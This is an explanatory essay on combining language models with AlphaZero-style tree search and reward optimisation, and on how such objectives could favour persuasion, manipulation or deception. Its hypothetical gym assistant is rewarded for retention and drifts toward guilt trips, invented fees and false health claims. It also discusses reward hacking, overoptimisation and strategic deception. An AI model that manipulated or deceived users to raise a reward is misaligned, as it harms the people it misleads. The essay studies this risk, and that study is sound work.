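# Language models joined to AlphaZero-style planning: how search toward a goal could amplify persuasion, and what the evidence shows

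## How language models write and how AlphaZero plans

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, and it picks each move by looking ahead through possible continuations of the game. Both rely on a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, but engineers train the language model to continue text as a person might have and AlphaZero to win. The two can be combined so that a search toward some goal decides what the language model writes, and researchers have asked whether such text would persuade people more effectively and less honestly.

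### Writing one token at a time

The model reads the text so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A page of prose takes several hundred such rounds. The probability of a whole text x₁, …, xₙ is therefore a product of single predictions:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

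Here P(x₂ | x₁) means the probability of the second token given the first. Training runs the model over enormous amounts of human writing and adjusts the parameters to make this product as large as possible for that writing. The calculation includes only the tokens in the text, not whether the reader later bought the car or caught the train.

A language model trained only to continue text has no fixed goal for a conversation beyond plausible continuation. Its training text includes the words of buyers and sellers, doctors and quacks, and it uses the same parameters to continue all of them. The same model will continue a landlord's letter with a demand for rent and the tenant's reply with a request for another week.

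A language model that only produces plausible continuations can still look purposeful. *Planning in LLMs*, a forum post that compares language models with DeepMind's Go programs, points out that people wrote most of the training text with some intention, and that a model trained on it inherits part of that intention. The post uses the example of Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a car with a weak engine has to roll backwards before it can climb the hill ahead. A network that has only learned to copy expert drivers will also roll backwards, without any plan, because experts do so at that point. The network is hypothetical, but the example suggests that a model with no fixed goal won't necessarily seem aimless.

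Experiments in Go have measured the difference between imitating experts and trying to win. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go program. The researchers trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the expert's next move, much as a language model is trained to predict the next token. The network predicted 57.0% of moves correctly on positions it had not seen. The researchers then made a copy with the same structure and parameters and trained it further toward "the correct goal of winning games". The copy won more than 80% of its games against the original network.

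AlphaGo Zero, a successor that used no human games, showed the same difference between predicting human moves and winning. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, compared it with an identical network trained on human games. The human-trained network was better at predicting professionals' moves (54.3% against 49.0%), but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

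Several terms from these experiments also apply to language models. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in a situation. Both of AlphaGo's move-choosing networks are policies, and so is a language model, whose actions are tokens. An *objective* is the quantity that engineers build or train a system to increase, and *reward* is its numerical form in training. AlphaGo's reward was zero after every move until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. *Reinforcement learning* is training that makes actions followed by higher reward more likely. Training raised the probability of every move AlphaGo's network had played in a practice game if it won, and lowered them all if it lost. This method is crude because lost games also contain good moves, but over enough games the good moves appear more often in wins.

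Later training can give a language model an objective in this way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare alternative replies to the same message, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which reply they prefer, and reinforcement learning then shifts the language model toward replies with high predicted scores. Commercial chatbots have generally had some training of this kind. They still write by predicting the next token, but the training has helped shape the probabilities they assign. It usually rewards single replies based on raters' preferences and sets no goal for where the conversation should end up.

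### Looking ahead in Go

A Go position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences, too many to search. AlphaGo reduces the search by examining mainly the moves that look promising. It also stops searching well before the end of the game and estimates the outcome from there.

AlphaZero gets both shortcuts from one network, written (p, v) = f(s). The input s is the current position. The output p is the policy, a probability for each move. The output v is the *value estimate*, which predicts how likely the player whose turn it is will be to reach the goal from that position. A value of +1 means a certain win for that player and −1 a certain loss. The value of a dead-drawn chess position is 0.

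Tree search looks ahead by simulating sequences of actions and responses. AlphaZero uses a variant called Monte Carlo tree search. The current position is the root of the tree, and each possible move is a branch to a new position. The tree grows one simulation at a time, and each simulation has four steps: selection, expansion, evaluation and backup. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for every move during training.

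In *selection* the program walks down the existing tree from the root. At each position s it takes the move a with the highest score on this formula:

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average value from earlier simulations that took move a. P(s,a) is the prior, the probability that the network's policy assigned to the move before any search. N(s,a) is the number of times simulations have taken the move so far, and Σ N(s,b) is the sum of those counts over every move b available in the position. The number c sets the weight given to exploration. It was constant in AlphaGo Zero. In AlphaZero, according to *Chess AI* (2021), it grows slowly as the visits accumulate.

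The left-hand term favours moves that have done well. The right-hand term is a bonus for moves that the policy rates highly and the search has rarely tried, and a move's bonus shrinks each time the search tries it. *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025) explains that an older formula, UCT, had a similar bonus without the policy's prior. The search therefore had no indication in advance of which moves were worth trying.

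For example, suppose c is 1 and the search has visited a position's three moves 100 times in total, so the square root is 10.

| Move | Prior P | Visits N | Average value Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 60 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.1 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.4 | 36 | −0.05 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

The next simulation takes B, although A has the better average and prior, because B's average is still uncertain after only four visits. If that simulation returns a poor value of −0.6, B's average falls to −0.08 and its score to about 0.09, so the following simulation goes back to A.

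*Expansion* happens when the walk reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The program adds the position, with a branch for each legal move and every visit count at zero. In the *evaluation* step, the program runs the network once on the new position. The network's policy sets the priors on the new branches, and its value estimate becomes the result of the simulation. If the new position ends the game, the program uses the true result under the rules instead of an estimate. AlphaGo also played a fast, rough game to the end from the new position and averaged the outcome with the value estimate, but AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero dropped this step.

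*Backup* carries the result back along the path to the root. Each move on the path gains one visit, and its Q becomes the mean of all the results passed back through it. The result's sign flips at each level because a position that is good for one player is equally bad for the other. This lets the program choose the opponent's moves inside the tree with the same formula, applied from the opponent's side.

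When the simulations run out, the program plays the most visited move at the root, or in training often picks among the moves in proportion to their visits. A move can reach a high average by luck on a single visit, but it collects hundreds of visits only if it continues to score well as the search returns to it. The visit counts therefore form a second policy, usually better than the network's first guess. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) adds the condition that the value estimates must be accurate enough, because the search concentrates its visits wherever those estimates are high. Averaging gives some protection against inaccurate estimates, since errors in different parts of a large subtree tend to cancel.

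Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo Zero in a tournament both with search and without it. The full program, with search, reached an Elo rating of 5,185. The bare network, which played whatever move its policy rated highest, reached 3,055. A gap of 200 points means that the stronger player wins three games in four. Training can also make a program strong without search during play. The AlphaGo copy that had trained on winning used no search and still won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 simulations for every move.

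### Learning from self-play

*Self-play* means training a system on interactions with copies of itself. AlphaZero begins with random parameters and plays badly. For each position in each game it stores the search's visit-count policy, written π, and once the game is over it adds the outcome z, which is −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The squared term measures the gap between the value estimate and the actual outcome. The middle term shrinks as the network's policy p gets closer to the search's policy π. The last term is a standard penalty on large parameters θ, and its c is unrelated to the c in the selection formula.

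So the network learns to predict immediately what the search needed 800 simulations to find. The next search starts from those better predictions and looks further ahead, and its visit counts become the next training target. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) describes this as distilling the improved policy back into the network. The program also adds random noise to the priors at the root so that the search sometimes tries moves to which the network gives a low probability. For chess, the loop ran for 44 million games.

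*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reported that AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6 of 1,000 games against the chess program Stockfish. AlphaZero also won 91.2% of its shogi games against the champion program Elmo and 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero.

AlphaZero's method can learn different games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each one. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network that has learned chess cannot play Go well.

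### Four conditions that hold in Go

AlphaZero started with no knowledge of strategy, but its designers had given it the complete rules. The program can list the legal moves in any position, at most 362 in Go, counting the pass. Conversation barely has such rules. A language model's vocabulary is a finite list, so one can treat each token as a move, but any token may follow any other. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single reply of 100 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible forms, more than the number of sequences in a whole game of Go. Nearly all of them are gibberish, to which a trained model assigns low probability. An immense number of sensible replies remains, and there is no set of rules for sorting them.

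The rules also give AlphaZero an exact simulator. In Go, for example, the program can compute the exact board that follows any move, and both players can see the whole board. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of neural tree search in fields other than games, notes that AlphaZero needs a model of its environment to search at all. Conversation has no exact simulator, because the other person's beliefs are hidden and their replies can only be guessed. A second language model can generate those guesses, but the search then explores that model's predictions, which may differ from what a real person would say.

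A commenter under *Planning in LLMs* considers this the crucial difference. The tree of possible games contains everything there is to know about Go, so a program with a perfect simulator can keep gaining knowledge of the game for as long as it runs. A language model that learned from scratch on another model's feedback would have no such source of new knowledge, and the commenter expects it to end up producing bizarre strings that exploit the teacher's weaknesses. A learned simulator can be good enough if real play keeps correcting it, as with MuZero, a later DeepMind program that learned its own model of each game. In conversation, people would have to provide the corrections. The commenter's objection is strong against closed loops between models but much weaker once outside information comes in, and the commenter also proposes asking a human to settle the most consequential unknowns.

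Go also has a clear winner, although human scoring rules are ambiguous if play stops before the territories are settled. AlphaGo Zero therefore trained under stricter rules that a machine can apply to any final board. Most conversations end without a clear winner. A designer can formally meet this condition by choosing a score, such as whether a sale went through or how many stars the customer gave, but that score may capture little of what the two speakers wanted from the exchange.

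The last condition is that the players' interests are exactly opposed. Silver and colleagues restricted AlphaGo to two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's reward is the other's with the sign reversed. This lets one network play both sides with a single value estimate. It also makes self-play a safe way to prepare for unfamiliar opponents, because an opponent who departs from the best reply to perfect play can only do worse. People in conversation have opposed interests only sometimes, and only in part. Two people haggling over a used car disagree about the price, though both may want the sale. A customer who asks a pharmacist about a dose shares the pharmacist's goal, so a planner that treated the customer as an opponent would mispredict the customer's answers.

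## Ways of joining a language model to search

Engineers have joined language models to search even though conversation meets few of the conditions that hold in Go. In 2023 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told Wired that Gemini, the language model the company was then building, would combine "some of the strengths of AlphaGo-type systems with the amazing language capabilities" of large models. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind founder shares details on Gemini, Google's next-gen response to GPT-4*, the borrowed techniques included reinforcement learning and tree search, which the company hoped would improve problem-solving and planning.

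Hassabis's description fits several quite different designs, all of which use an objective to influence the text. A *hybrid system* is one in which search or optimisation toward an objective either chooses a language model's output or trains the model that writes it. The objective must concern what a reply achieves or how well it scores. This excludes ordinary language-model training, which is also optimisation but aims to make human text as probable as possible.

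### Four places for the objective

Suppose a gym wants its chat assistant to stop members from cancelling. Its engineers could put that goal in a separate planner, a program that chooses among finished replies, the language model's training, or the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

A separate planner chooses from a short menu of actions, such as asking why the member wants to leave, offering a free month or simply processing the cancellation. It estimates which action is most likely to keep the member, and the language model writes a message to match. Meta's Cicero, an agent for the negotiation game Diplomacy, works roughly this way, with a planner that picks moves and a language model that writes messages to fit them. Using a short menu avoids most of the difficulty of searching over text, but the planner affects only what the assistant tries to do in each message. The language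 model still phrases the message by imitating people, as it usually does. The objective is written in the planner's code. An engineer can log each plan and compare it with the message sent, but the member sees only the message.

With selection at the time of answering, the program chooses among complete replies. The language model drafts, say, twelve, a second network predicts how likely each is to keep the member at the gym, and the program sends the one with the highest score. A more elaborate version also simulates the member's answers and looks several turns ahead. GDP-Zero, a research system that tries to persuade people to give to charity, works this way. In this method the objective is in the scoring network, outside the language model. The gym's engineers can read the scores and the rejected drafts, but the member can't tell that the reply was chosen from twelve. The engineers can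 turn the selection off by generating only one draft.

Training puts the optimisation into the model's parameters. The gym could use reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each conversation after which the member was still paying a month later, and 0 otherwise. It could also use self-play, with a copy of the model in the role of the member. After training, the assistant writes one token at a time with no planner or scorer attached, so there is no search to turn off. The developer has the reward program and the training records, but anyone who downloads the model has only its parameters, and must work out the objective from the model's behaviour or trust the developer's description. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, released the parameters of its model R1 to the public, but outsiders know what the training rewarded because *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains it.

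Search can also take place inside the model's written reasoning. Many current models write a long passage before the reply, where they can compare options. For example, a gym's assistant might write that a free month would probably keep a member until March, while a pause for her injury might keep her for years. No outside program stores a tree or counts visits. The objective comes from the gym's instructions to the assistant, from earlier training, or from both. People with access to the reasoning can inspect it more easily than the model's parameters, but the operator can hide it from the member. The reasoning also isn't guaranteed to stay readable. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, mixed languages in its reasoning when its training had no reward for keeping to one.

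Developers often combine these designs, and they can convert one into another. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) mention in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that Meta further trained its model Llama 2 on the highest-scoring of several replies. A user of the finished model can't recover the scores or the rejected replies from that training.

### What selection among drafts can do

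The simplest form of selection is *best-of-k*: generate k drafts and send the one that the scoring model rates highest. To see how much this achieves, imagine all the replies that the language model might give to one message, lined up from lowest score to highest, with common replies taking up more of the line than rare ones. Call the left end 0 and the right end 1. A single draft falls at a random point on the line. The best of k drafts falls below a point t only when all k of them do, and the probability of that is tᵏ. Its density at t is the derivative, k·tᵏ⁻¹, so its average position is

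∫₀¹ t · k·tᵏ⁻¹ dt = k/(k+1)

For k = 12 this gives 12/13, or about the 92nd percentile of the model's own output. Two drafts reach the 67th percentile on average and a hundred reach the 99th, so the early drafts bring most of the gain. Beirami and colleagues prove that the win rate, which is how often the selected reply outscores a single ordinary draft, can't exceed the same fraction.

The 92nd percentile of a weak model's output can still be poor. Guo and colleagues give an example from AIME 2024, a school mathematics contest, though their method selects the most common answer instead of the highest-scoring one. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without special training in long reasoning, solved 9.3% of the problems in one attempt and 13.4% by majority vote over 64 attempts. R1 solved 79.8% in one attempt. Persuasion should have the same limit, because the gym can't select a moving appeal that the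 model never drafts.

Selection also moves the system away from the original language model. Researchers measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each reply the new system sends, take the logarithm of how many times more probable that reply has become, then average over all the replies. The result is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-k the divergence is at most

ln k − (k−1)/k

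which for k = 12 is 2.48 − 0.92, or about 1.57. Many papers have quoted this as the exact value. Beirami and colleagues show that it is only an upper limit, with the example of a model that has two possible replies, each with probability one half. Selection can at most raise the better reply to certainty, a divergence of ln 2 or about 0.69, while the formula keeps growing with k. The formula is nearly exact when the same draft hardly ever comes up twice, as one would expect with long replies. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) obtains the same limit by another route and extends it to other measures of divergence.

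Researchers like a small divergence because it suggests that the model has kept its abilities. The limit also means that selection needs a great many drafts to reach a larger divergence. A divergence of 10 would take at least 60,000 for every reply. According to Beirami and colleagues, choosing block by block instead of waiting for whole replies generally gives a similar trade-off with about a tenth of the drafts, which is still a lot. Reinforcement learning does its extra computation once, in training, and each reply afterwards takes no more than usual.

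### Training toward a score with an anchor

Reinforcement learning for language models usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the original. The training tries to make the average reward, minus λ times the divergence, as large as possible. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/λ)

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives reply y, r(y) is the reward for that reply, and π(y) is its probability after ideal training. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and dividing by the total over all replies makes the probabilities add up to 1.

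Suppose a member asks whether the gym's classes will help her back. The original model gives a plain reply (many people find that they help) with probability 0.9 and an exaggerated one (they cure back pain within a month) with probability 0.1. The reward model, which predicts whether she will stay, scores the plain reply 0.4 and the exaggerated one 0.6. At λ = 0.1, the two weights are 0.9·e⁴ ≈ 49.1 and 0.1·e⁶ ≈ 40.3. Dividing each by their sum gives new probabilities of about 0.55 for the plain reply and 0.45 for the exaggerated one. The table shows how these probabilities change as the penalty gets weaker.

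| Penalty λ | Plain reply | Exaggerated reply |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

Every row uses the same rewards, which differ by only 0.2. The formula divides this difference by λ and puts the result in an exponent, which multiplies the odds of the exaggerated reply by 2.7 at λ = 0.2, by 7.4 at λ = 0.1 and by 55 at λ = 0.05.

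The claim about curing back pain is false, but the formula has no term for truth. If the reward model had scored the claim below the plain reply, a weaker penalty would have made the claim rarer.

Best-of-12 on the same two replies sends the exaggerated one unless all twelve drafts are plain, which has a probability of 0.9¹² ≈ 0.28. It therefore sends the exaggerated reply 72% of the time, at a divergence of only about 1.09. Best-of-k also ignores how far apart the scores are. With scores of 0.401 and 0.400, the result would still be 72%, whereas the anchored formula would hardly change the model's original probabilities. A small error in the scoring model can therefore have a large effect under best-of-k. Under either method, optimising hard for a flawed score can eventually make the real outcome worse, which researchers call overoptimisation.

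Training only approximates the ideal formula. For R1, the training program sampled a group of answers to each question, scored them, then subtracted the group's average from each score and divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the correct answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes correct answers more probable and wrong ones less probable, while a divergence penalty limits how far the model moves from a reference model.

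### Borderline cases

A chatbot tuned on user ratings counts as a hybrid system because its developers trained it toward a predicted score. This makes the category very broad, and how strongly a system is optimised matters more than whether it falls in the category. The last stage of R1's training mixed reasoning problems with general requests. Its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of user preference, rose from 62.1 to 87.6 during that stage, while its score on a set of hard science questions rose only from 71.2 to 71.5. So a model's answers can become much more appealing while its accuracy on science questions barely changes. Guo and colleagues used only hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning on tasks without a reliable reward, because a model can find shortcuts to a high score when another model scores its answers.

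When a language model calls a chess engine, the engine searches for a winning move and the language model reports it. The model may add a friendly explanation, but it writes this as it would any other text. The search chooses only the move, and no part of the system compares possible wordings by their effect on the reader. That would change if the program ranked several explanations by how likely each was to get a customer to buy more lessons.

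Reasoning models such as R1 count as joined to search because of their training, which rewarded correct answers in mathematics and code. R1 solved 61.8% of a set of contest problems from 2024, writing 8,793 tokens of reasoning on average, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens. R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest, and its reasoning included checking steps and going back to try another approach. Guo and colleagues call this "in-context search". A model without such training can also write text that looks like a search by imitating how people write, much as the imitation driver in the Mountain Car example rolls backwards without a plan. It is hard to tell from the text alone whether the written comparison of approaches determined the answer.

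AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves theorems, is the closest of these cases to AlphaZero. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes its network of 3 billion parameters, which first trained as a language model on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics. The network then learned to imitate some 300,000 steps from human-written proofs before entering an AlphaZero-style loop. In this loop, it writes possible proof steps as text and estimates how many more steps the proof needs, and a tree search explores the promising steps. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, carries out each step and rejects invalid ones. Each step earns a reward of −1, so the search favours short proofs, and the network trains on the results.

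AlphaProof is therefore a hybrid system in both its training and its search at answering time, but it has nobody to persuade, because Lean checks its proofs and eloquence has no effect on the result. Lean lets mathematicians write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, so the designers made AlphaProof's environment refuse any step that relies on it. Lean also checks only the proof of the formal statement, not whether that statement matches the original problem. A language model translated about a million ordinary problems into some 80 million formal ones, not always faithfully. This did little harm in training, since AlphaProof could still practise proving or disproving a mistranslated problem, but experts translated the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems by hand.

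The program solved three of that contest's five non-geometry problems, taking two to three days of computing for each. Together with a separate geometry system, it scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal. Hubert and colleagues also found that raising the search from two minutes to twelve hours of processor time increased the share of past Olympiad problems solved from 33.2% to 43.7%. Training reduced the amount of search needed. The final version solved about 30% with 300 simulations per problem, while earlier versions solved fewer even with far more simulations.

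### Tree search in board games and in reasoning

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) compared search run outside a language model with search that the model writes out itself. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, trained a 2.7-billion-parameter network only on the text of board games. Given a chess position, the model lists the legal moves with an estimated chance of winning for each. It can also write the position that follows a move, so a single model supplies the policy, the value estimates and the simulator.

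For *external search*, a separate program ran Monte Carlo tree search and called the model at every new position, with no game engine to correct the model. When the model's output was malformed, the program gave that branch a value of minus infinity and avoided it from then on. For *internal search*, the researchers trained the model on search trees written as text, so that it produced a whole tree and a final choice in one pass. In one position, the model first rated a move to d6 highest, then found the only winning move, a capture on g6, in its written search. The model played better when it wrote larger trees.

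The chess ratings for external search give a rough estimate of how much the model and the search each contributed. Tree search with random play and no trained model reached an estimated Elo of 805. The model without search reached 2,923, and the two together reached 3,209 with 2,000 simulations per move. Search therefore added 286 points to an already very strong model, far less than the 2,130 points it added to AlphaGo Zero. This comparison somewhat overstates the model's contribution, because the model learned its move values from Stockfish, a search program. The researchers also warn that the ratings are inexact, because the scale is based on fast games and their searching versions could not play at that speed.

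No engine scores conversations the way Stockfish scores chess positions. Schultz and colleagues call it an open question how to design good value functions for general conversation. Their own model was trained only on games and cannot converse. They expect no fundamental obstacle to training a larger model on both games and ordinary language, but that would make the model fluent without giving it a way to score an unfinished conversation.

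DeepSeek ran into a similar problem even in mathematics, where final answers are easy to check. Guo and colleagues report that they tried to copy AlphaGo's method while developing R1. They prompted the model to break its answers into marked steps, ran Monte Carlo tree search over the steps with a trained value model as guide, and used the answers it found to train both models for the next round. There were far more possible continuations than in chess. The team limited how many the search could try at each point, but then the model could get stuck on a line of reasoning that was only decent. The value model guided every step, so its errors directly affected the answers, and the team found it hard to train one that could judge a half-finished solution. AlphaGo had improved with each round of training because its value estimates improved, and the team could not reproduce that with R1.

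DeepSeek's researchers settled on reinforcement learning that scored finished answers and let the model search through its own writing. They added that their failures don't prove tree search can't work, and that it can still improve answers when a good value model already exists. Other researchers have kept working on the method. *DeepSearch* (2025) builds a modified Monte Carlo tree search into reinforcement learning. It compares the unexplored ends of the whole tree and picks the most promising, rather than working down from the root each time. This may avoid some of DeepSeek's difficulties, but it depends on answers that a program can mark right or wrong, and the gym has no such check for a half-finished chat.

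Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) describes a looser kind of search in a commercial model, which uses "parallel thinking and reinforcement learning to test multiple hypotheses at once". According to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, the training drew on data from multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* adds that the model generates many ideas at the same time and can revise or combine them before it answers. This description doesn't specify whether a separate scorer ranks the drafts or the model weighs them in its own reasoning, so an outsider can't tell which part of the system contains the objective.

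Deep Think works in ordinary language, whereas AlphaProof needed experts to translate its problems. But the extra thinking took time, and InfoQ (2025) judged the model unsuitable for interactive uses such as chat. A persuasive system that has to answer within seconds would have the same problem with heavy search, unless its developers had done the optimisation during training.

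## Persuasion, manipulation and deception as things an objective can reward

The gym's assistant favours whichever messages keep members, however its engineers join search to the language model. One message might point out that a member's blood pressure has fallen since she joined, another might make her feel guilty about letting down her trainer, and a third might mention a made-up cancellation fee. All three could work equally well. Most people would judge them differently, but researchers disagree about how to distinguish persuasion, manipulation and deception.

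### What the words mean

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, start with influence in general and set aside coercion, such as threats of violence, and exploitation, which takes unfair advantage of someone's circumstances. They define *persuasion* as influence on a belief or action that the person could in principle resist, whether the methods are legitimate or illegitimate. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, uses the word more narrowly, for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. The wider definition suits experiments better because a system told to change someone's opinion will probably mix legitimate and illegitimate methods, as Jones and Bergen (2024) point out in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*.

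El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of persuasion, rational persuasion and *manipulation*. An AI system's output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to change a user's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it is likely to change them by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making. One conversation can contain both; in their example, a fitness coach cites proven health benefits and also shames the client about his body.

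*Deception* is manipulation that works by causing false beliefs. The invented fee is deceptive, but the guilt trip isn't necessarily, because the trainer may really be disappointed. *Fabrication* means presenting a claim as evidence when the available evidence doesn't support it. A language model can do this without detecting that the claim is unsupported.

Jones and Bergen add that manipulation is covert. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, also think manipulation probably has to be covert. In their view, someone who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) notes that guilt trips don't fit this distinction well. The gym member may see exactly what the assistant is doing and feel guilty anyway, but she isn't being coerced, because she can still cancel.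 El-Sayed and colleagues' definition handles her case better because it doesn't require the influence to be hidden.

### The dispute over intent

Deception, in the ordinary sense, requires intent, so a forecaster who gets tomorrow's weather wrong hasn't deceived anyone. Researchers disagree about whether language models have intentions or beliefs, so they also disagree about whether a definition of deception for these models should require intent.

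El-Sayed and colleagues leave intent out of their definitions of AI outputs, which depend on a message's likely effects. Jones and Bergen leave intent out of their definition of deception, which they admit makes the term broader than usual. They do so because experiments often can't show why a model produced a falsehood, and because accidental falsehoods also degrade the information people rely on. They use *strategic deception* for the narrower case in which a system deceives selectively, depending on its rewards or instructions, and could produce true output if it had a reason to.

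Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation along four dimensions: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward in training. It has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective, which doesn't require consciousness. They leave open whether manipulation requires intent. If it doesn't, a system that tried a harmful trick once, at random, during training would count as manipulative. Requiring intent would avoid this, but researchers have not agreed on how to measure it. Carroll and colleagues report broad agreement that deception requires the deceiver to intend someone to believe what the deceiver thinks is false.

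*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on scheming by AI systems, similarly counts an agent as deceptive only if it misleads another while privately keeping an accurate picture of the facts. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) builds on El-Sayed and colleagues' framework but puts intent back, defining manipulation as "deliberately" getting around a person's capacity to reason.

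One test of intent that Carroll and colleagues discuss is whether the system had alternatives and whether the action it chose was at least as good as any of them by its own predictions and goals. This is hard to apply to an ordinary language model, because its predictions about the world are hard to read from its parameters. It is easier with a separate planner or scoring network, because engineers can read the predicted effect of each option. Training the same objective into the language model makes the test hard to apply again.

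For legal purposes, *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests looking at the intent of the designers, the product or the user, or asking whether harm was foreseeable, as in negligence. The gym's engineers may never have wanted the assistant to invent a fee, but they could have foreseen that it might when they rewarded it only for keeping members. The cause of a false statement also affects how to fix it. Better information might stop a model from misquoting the gym's prices by accident, but it won't help much if the model misquotes them because that keeps members.

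### Persuading a judge without lying

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked how far a speaker can influence a perfectly rational listener who knows what the speaker is doing. In their main example, a judge initially puts the probability that a defendant is guilty at 0.3. She wants the correct verdict, so she convicts if her estimate reaches 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses in advance which investigation to carry out, the judge sees his choice, and he must report the result truthfully.

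If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge always acquits. If he uncovers the whole truth, she convicts every guilty defendant and nobody else, so her conviction rate is 30%. He can get more convictions with an investigation that is only partly informative.

The judge updates her belief by Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Under this rule her possible beliefs after the report, weighted by how likely each report is, must average out to her starting belief of 0.3. Let q be the probability that she convicts. Her belief is at least 0.5 whenever she convicts and can't be below 0 otherwise, so

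0.5 · q + 0 · (1 − q) ≤ 0.3

and q is at most 0.6. To reach this limit, the prosecutor must leave her belief at exactly 0.5 when she convicts and exactly 0 when she acquits. He needs a test that comes out positive for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. Comparing shoe sizes with a footprint might work this way, if the culprit's size is common. The probability of a positive result is then 0.3 + 0.7 · 3/7 = 0.6, and the probability of guilt after a positive result is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. A negative result proves innocence.

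For 100 defendants, 30 of them guilty, the results are:

| Investigation | Guilty convicted | Innocent convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Whole truth | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Prosecutor's best | 30 | 30 | 70 |

The prosecutor's best investigation doubles the convictions he would get from the whole truth, and half of the people convicted are innocent. The judge does no better than if she had heard nothing. (At exactly 0.5 either verdict is equally good for her, and the model assumes that she convicts. A slightly more accurate test would remove the need for this assumption and bring the rate to just under 0.6.)

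So optimised influence doesn't need lies. The prosecutor gains by controlling which facts the judge learns. This is not deception by the definitions above, because every report is true and the judge's belief is accurate: half of the defendants who test positive are guilty.

### When the assumptions fail

The result depends on the prosecutor committing beforehand to an investigation and to reporting whatever it finds. Some institutions enforce similar commitments. In the United States, *Brady v. Maryland* requires prosecutors to disclose evidence favourable to the accused, and medical researchers must register a clinical trial before enrolling patients if they want a major journal to consider it. If the prosecutor could announce "guilty" without penalty, he would do so every time. A rational judge would then ignore him, and the conviction rate would return to 0.

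Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the persuader can do without part of this commitment. He may withhold results as long as the judge knows which investigation he ran and can verify what he does report, because she will draw her own conclusions from his silence. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) shows that if she suspects he ran further tests without telling her, his payoff can be lower than it would be under full commitment.

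The other assumption is that the listener is rational and understands how the information is generated (Kamenica, 2019, *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*). With such a listener, no other form of communication gives the prosecutor a bigger gain than commitment does. This limit doesn't apply to a gullible judge, who would convict all 100 defendants if she believed every announcement of guilt.

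Ordinary conversation rarely meets either assumption. A careful listener gives less weight to what an uncommitted speaker says, but a trusting one may believe far more than the evidence supports. The gym's assistant follows a fixed policy once training ends, which is a little like commitment, but the member has never seen the policy and can't adjust for it.

### Hard cases

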